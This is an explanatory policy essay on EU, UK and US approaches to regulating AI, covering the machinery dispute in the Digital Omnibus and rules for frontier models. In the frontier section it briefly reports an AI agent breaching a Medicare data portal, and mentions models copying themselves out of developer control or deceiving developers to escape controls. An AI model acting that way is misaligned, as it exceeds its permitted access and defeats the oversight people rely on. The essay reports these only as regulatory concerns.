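The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again. But many older systems will be exempt from these duties. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes.

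Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU had only given itself more time. That seems fair for the listed uses, whose requirements stay much the same, but for machinery the Omnibus changed more than the date.

### How machinery moved to sector law

The AI Act has two routes for AI in products that EU law already regulates. Annex I of the Act lists the product laws in two sections:

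- **Section A**, which includes toys, lifts and medical devices, uses direct application. The manufacturer must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as the product's own law, though it can combine much of the paperwork.
- **Section B**, which includes cars and aircraft, uses application through sector law. Very little of the AI Act applies directly, and the EU adds AI requirements to the product's own rules over time.

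The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Ståhl and Romani, leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation, give the example of a forklift truck that uses AI to detect people and brake. Before the move, its manufacturer would have had to comply with machinery law on the truck's safety and with the AI Act on matters such as training data, logs and human oversight. Machinery law will cover both once the Commission has added the AI requirements to it.

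Manufacturers said that two sets of rules meant paying twice, but the amount is disputed. ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs where a company can reuse existing systems, and considers it too low (*Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus*, 2026). DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, claims savings of up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized firm (*AI omnibus*, 2026), about fifteen times the top of the Commission's range. The union federation industriAll Europe asked for evidence that the burden was disproportionate, which was reasonable given how far apart these figures are.

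A 2025 study by Hacker, Kilian and Costas, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, also suggested moving from the Section A model towards the Section B one. The German government then pushed hard for looser rules. Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted to "exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket", according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

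On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament backed moving every Section A product to Section B, as DIGITALEUROPE (2026) reported. National governments refused in April, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026), and talks broke down over the issue at the end of that month, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The compromise of 7 May moved only machinery. VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, wanted the move, but said during the talks that it would rather keep the original rules than accept a confusing halfway solution.

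#### The unions' objections

Unions opposed the change because the AI Act's safeguards would no longer apply to machines automatically. industriAll Europe called the result weaker and more fragmented. It also pointed out that the EU's new Machinery Regulation had already reduced the categories of machinery needing outside assessment from 25 to six during negotiations in 2023. (Two of the six, however, cover safety functions that rely on machine learning.)

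Ståhl and Romani argue that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that nobody knows how completely its safeguards will carry over. They describe machinery as stranded until August 2028, but this overstates the effect of the move, because the high-risk duties for toys and medical devices have also been postponed until then. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

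Their worry about what carries over is better founded. The Omnibus requires the Commission to write rules reflecting the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The list omits the duties on deployers, one of which would have required an employer to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

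The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects more broadly in *The AI Omnibus* that machinery law may deal with physical safety, but AI in a machine can also affect the pace of work and who does which task. The Act partly addresses this by separately listing as high-risk software that monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks based on their behaviour. Such software should stay under the Act even if it runs on a factory machine.

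#### What the Commission must do by August 2028

The Commission must add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Before they take effect, Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, and either can extend this by two more. To allow for an extension, the Commission needs to adopt the acts by about the start of April 2028, and manufacturers will want the text well before that.

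The wording for machinery is fairly strict. The Commission must ensure that the AI Act's requirements "are reflected" and that protection is consistent with the Act, whereas for aircraft, which were in Section B from the start, it only has to take the requirements "into account". Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the ones written for the AI Act.

But if the Commission misses the deadline, the high-risk requirements will not apply to machines, because the Act no longer imposes them directly. This is a real risk, since the EU has just had to postpone these duties, partly because technical work was late.

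### Conflicting and changing interpretations

Supporters of a horizontal law say it keeps rules consistent because banks and hospitals follow the same text. The machinery dispute shows that such a law can also create conflicts by adding a second set of duties to products that already had one. Medical devices, toys and the rest of Section A are still subject to both sets. The Commission can exempt these products from particular AI Act duties where the product law protects people at least as well.

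*EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026) reports that the consumer organisation BEUC sees this as a back door for deregulation. The scope for that is fairly limited, because the Commission may not reduce the Act's overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can block each decision.

Under a sectoral approach, two regulators or two general laws can conflict. Data protection law requires a British employer to collect no more personal data than it needs. Equality law makes the employer liable for bias that it might find only by collecting data on applicants' ethnicity. Malcolm told the committee that minimising data can sometimes create more bias. British law allows some use of sensitive data to monitor equality, and the ICO has issued guidance on bias in AI, but the employer still has to reconcile the two laws.

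The Omnibus deals with this conflict in a single article. It lets developers and deployers in any field use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if other data is inadequate and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. A horizontal law can do this better than British regulators, who could publish joint guidance but cannot rewrite each other's statutes.

Malcolm said that companies also want to hear from all the relevant regulators at once, rather than one at a time. The ICO has run a test scheme for new products for five years, and he supported work on joint schemes. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, worried that large technology companies might play one regulator off against another. Computer Weekly reports that she wanted regulators to have better ways to share information and the power to carry out compulsory audits.

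In the United States, the larger problem is that guidance changes over time. In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published guidance on how Title VII applies to hiring software, then removed it from its website in January 2025, within days of the change of president. Congress had not changed the statute, but employers could no longer tell how the agency would apply it. *A question of style* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) notes that federal policy on AI often rests on non-binding guidelines for each sector. An agency can withdraw these without asking Congress.

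A statute is harder to reverse, but it doesn't guarantee stability. The EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it came into force and postponed its main duties before they had applied. However, this took a public proposal, months of negotiation and votes in Parliament and the Council, so companies and unions could see the change coming and argue for or against it.

### Which organisations prefer which approach?

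An organisation's position in this debate may depend partly on how many fields it works in. Trein, Lemke and Varone (2026) tested this in *Generalist and specialist roles of policy actors*, using a survey of more than 190 respondents working on banking, health, social welfare or AI policy in France, Germany and Switzerland. The researchers expected generalists, who are active in many fields, to favour rules that span sectors, and specialists to favour rules for their own sector.

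In the survey, trade unions and public interest groups were more likely to support encompassing regulation, while occupational groups and public administrations tended to prefer sectoral rules. The divide was sharper when respondents were asked whether their own field should come under a broader AI framework. Support for this was markedly lower in health, which has many specialists. The researchers call their evidence "indicative", which is appropriate for a sample of this size spread over three countries and several fields.

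The machinery dispute only partly fits the pattern. Unions defended the horizontal law and machinery makers wanted a law of their own, but DIGITALEUROPE and the German chancellor also favored the sectoral approach, though neither specializes in machinery. Their position probably had more to do with cost and competitiveness than with breadth of experience.

*Policy Integration for Realists* (Trein and Varone, 2026), a related paper that appears to use the same survey, found that a significant share of respondents considered an encompassing approach important. Most nevertheless thought that a fully integrated framework could not be enforced and that sectoral policies were more realistic. These were expectations, formed before respondents had seen the AI Act's high-risk duties in operation. Still, many respondents work in the organisations that would have to make such a framework work, so their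 doubts deserve some weight.

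## Can either approach govern the most capable models?

Sector regulators mostly act once somebody, such as a hospital or bank, uses a product. A frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) can cause harm before then. Suppose a developer trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Thieves could steal it during training. After training, the developer's staff might use it for months as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and it could break into other organisations' systems. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy, so nobody can recall the model.

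A horizontal law that classifies systems by use has the same difficulty, because a general-purpose model has no single use. If lawmakers treat every such model as high-risk because someone might screen job applicants with it, they burden thousands of harmless products. If they regulate only the finished hiring tool, its maker is responsible for faults in a model it may be unable to inspect.

### How the EU added rules for models

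The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. National governments added some in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the European Parliament wrote its own version the following June. France, Germany and Italy then argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which applies regardless of how they are used.

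Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

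A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new statute.

Developers of these models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and tampering, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Developers that sign the code write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model and normally bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary,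 but developers that don't sign must still meet the underlying duties. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now act through the AI Office to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the high-risk duties. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office responsibility for most systems that a developer builds on its own model, so the same body can examine both a model and the developer's chatbot that runs on it.

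These rules depend on the developer putting the model on the EU market. Once it plans to do so, its duties apply even during training. But a company that keeps a model for purely internal work, with no effect on outside customers or people's rights, may fall outside the rules. A developer could therefore use its most capable model for internal research in California without having any duties under them.

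### The business committee's ten gaps

Britain has no equivalent chapter. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models, but developers give it access voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report from a cross-party committee of MPs published on 18 November, points out that AISI "is not a regulator". It identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

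1. no definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable
2. no legal power to obtain access to models
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and internal use
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory incident reporting
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as published weights
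9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

Most of these concern what developers do before or at release, where sector regulators have the least to work with. The committee does not think one law would be enough. It suggests combining targeted legislation, digital rights, a duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

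#### Access to models

British regulators can demand information within their remits. The ICO can investigate how a developer used personal data, for example, and Ofcom can question an online platform about its risk assessments. Neither has a general power to test whether an unreleased model could help someone attack a power station.

The AI Act comes closer because it lets the AI Office test a model through its programming interface, or seek its source code, when documents are not enough to establish whether the developer complies or when the office is investigating systemic risk. But the Act does not require every frontier model to pass a government test before release. A dedicated law could include that requirement, but would not necessarily do so.

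Voluntary access has produced useful results. AISI found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). But a developer can refuse access when it expects an unwelcome result, which is when the test matters most.

#### Incident reporting

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government learned of it only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). If an agent did this to a British health service, the service would normally have to report a serious breach of personal data to the ICO within 72 hours of discovering it. Building the agent would not by itself give the developer a matching duty, even if the developer knew about the breach first.

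The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents. The code of practice gives them two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying itself out of the company's control. But the Act's definition of a serious incident centres on harm that has already happened, so a near miss might not qualify.

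A dedicated law fills this gap only if its definition is broad enough. California's frontier law, SB 53, covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. A data breach like the Australian one could fall outside both.

#### The power to stop a deployment

Here too, British powers depend on the type of harm. The ICO can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully, and the medicines regulator can take an unsafe device off the market. Neither power suits a model that is dangerous because it writes effective malware. In September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

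The AI Office has a power of this kind. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines for refusal. This works best for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and a British kill switch would have the same limit. Ministers could perhaps order a British data centre to stop running a model, but they could not switch off a server in Texas. For published weights, regulators would have to use a power to stop before release, so it would depend on testing the model first.

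### Would a British law cost Britain access?

The government has given several reasons for not legislating. At the Labour Party conference in September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

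Copyright law is a poor substitute for a safety law. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese cites, said the minister had overstated the law. He said a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban on training. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain, it dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had happened there.

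The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a better argument on 6 December, when he told the BBC that the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, and that Britain might lose access to them if it regulated. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called mandatory testing before release counter-productive for the same reason. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). He preferred preparedness, work with other countries and more British AI capacity.

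Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, but Reynolds was arguing that developers may not accept those terms.

The Centre for the Governance of AI found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, according to Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). Regulation may therefore delay or prevent some releases, but even with the AI Act, nearly nine in ten reached the EU without such a delay. Britain had delays without any AI statute, which suggests that other laws or commercial choices also matter.

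The comparison has limits. These figures can reflect very little experience of the AI Office's enforcement powers, which were less than three months old when Smith wrote. They also count a short delay to a minor model the same as the loss of a major one. And the EU has about 450 million people to Britain's roughly 70 million, so a developer that accepts European rules might not accept similar ones in Britain.

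Whether developers would leave Britain depends largely on what the law requires. A developer that already reports incidents to the EU could send Britain a similar report without much extra work, so it would have little reason to leave. A separate British test that delayed each release by two months would give it much more reason. Reynolds's argument is therefore fairly strong against a law that requires such a test, but weak against one that only requires incident reports.

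Constantin also reports a narrower worry among officials, that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. This worry deserves more weight, because a developer can show AISI a model before selling it in Britain, when British law has little hold over the company. If cooperation turned into enforcement, the developer might wait until release and then hand over only what the law required. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would reduce this risk, though developers would still wonder where their test results might end up.

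### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government has argued against a frontier law while seeking a new power over AI companies in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and health. It covers firms that provide relevant services in Britain, wherever they are established, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

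On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including agents that escape human oversight, and look at how to identify and report near misses. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government tabled an amendment a week later, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

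In her opinion piece, Smith reads the clause broadly. If an energy company uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if it is based abroad. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or make it run tests, and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith objects that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament would probably have only one real chance to examine it. Telecompaper describes a more modest aim of understanding AI security incidents and preventing repeats. The power's reach in practice will depend on the secondary legislation.

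On Smith's reading, the clause extends the sectoral approach up the supply chain. The government would have authority over the developer because an essential service depends on the developer's model. That could help with access and incident reporting for models in hospitals or power stations. It would do less about a model that no essential service uses, such as one that criminals download to attack those services.

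The clause also weakens Reynolds's argument. If compulsory inspection makes developers withhold their models, this power carries the same risk. Ministers could answer that a rarely used power limited to essential services would deter developers less than a duty on every release. But that is an argument for careful drafting, and it would apply to a frontier law too.

### A narrow law for frontier developers

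Some lawmakers want a law that covers only frontier developers and leaves other uses of AI to existing regulators. California has such a law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Those larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The companies must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, which the EU's rules only partly cover. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.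 The law protects whistleblowers, and fines for large developers can reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53 would fill some of the business committee's gaps, especially on incident reporting and whistleblowers. It doesn't give California the power to test a model before release or to stop one. Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although they can be fined for breaking their own published framework.

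Federal proposals in 2026 include a draft called the Great American AI Act and a bill called the FRONTIER Act. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November, proposes a stricter system than California's. It objects to companies deciding for themselves which models are dangerous. Federal agencies for standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health would instead have six months to jointly set and publish hazard levels and the safeguards for each, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

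This design would use sector expertise in a law about AI, drawing on health agencies' knowledge of pathogens and the energy department laboratories' knowledge of nuclear weapons. The comparison with nuclear safety is less convincing, because inspectors can weigh nuclear material, but a model's abilities can change when someone gives it new tools or better instructions. Six months is a short time to agree on a scale for measuring abilities that can change in this way.

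A federal law could also override some state laws, as the White House wants, so a weak federal law could leave California with less protection than it has now.

#### Objections to a narrow law

Thresholds based on computing power go out of date. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it a month later came close to the best American models on several tests. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it replies, and training thresholds don't count that computation.

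Supporters reply that a threshold only has to identify which companies to examine first. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. The EU combines a compute threshold with a power to designate other models, which seems better than a threshold alone, provided the Commission uses that power quickly.

It can also be unclear who the developer is. If a small company adapts a frontier model and removes its safeguards, the original developer may not know. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat the company making the change as a new developer if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, but removing safeguards can take far less than that.

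For people already affected by AI, the most important objection to a frontier law is that it does not address everyday harms. The CV sorter that ranked a mother 640th could run on a small, cheap model far below any threshold, so a frontier law would give her no explanation, human review or compensation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed its wider AI Bill partly for people like her.

Defenders of a narrow law can answer that it was never meant to do that, and that hiring and benefits should stay with the regulators who know them. This is reasonable if those regulators have enough money and power. In Britain, where the equality commission is short of money, a frontier law alone would leave her about where she is now.
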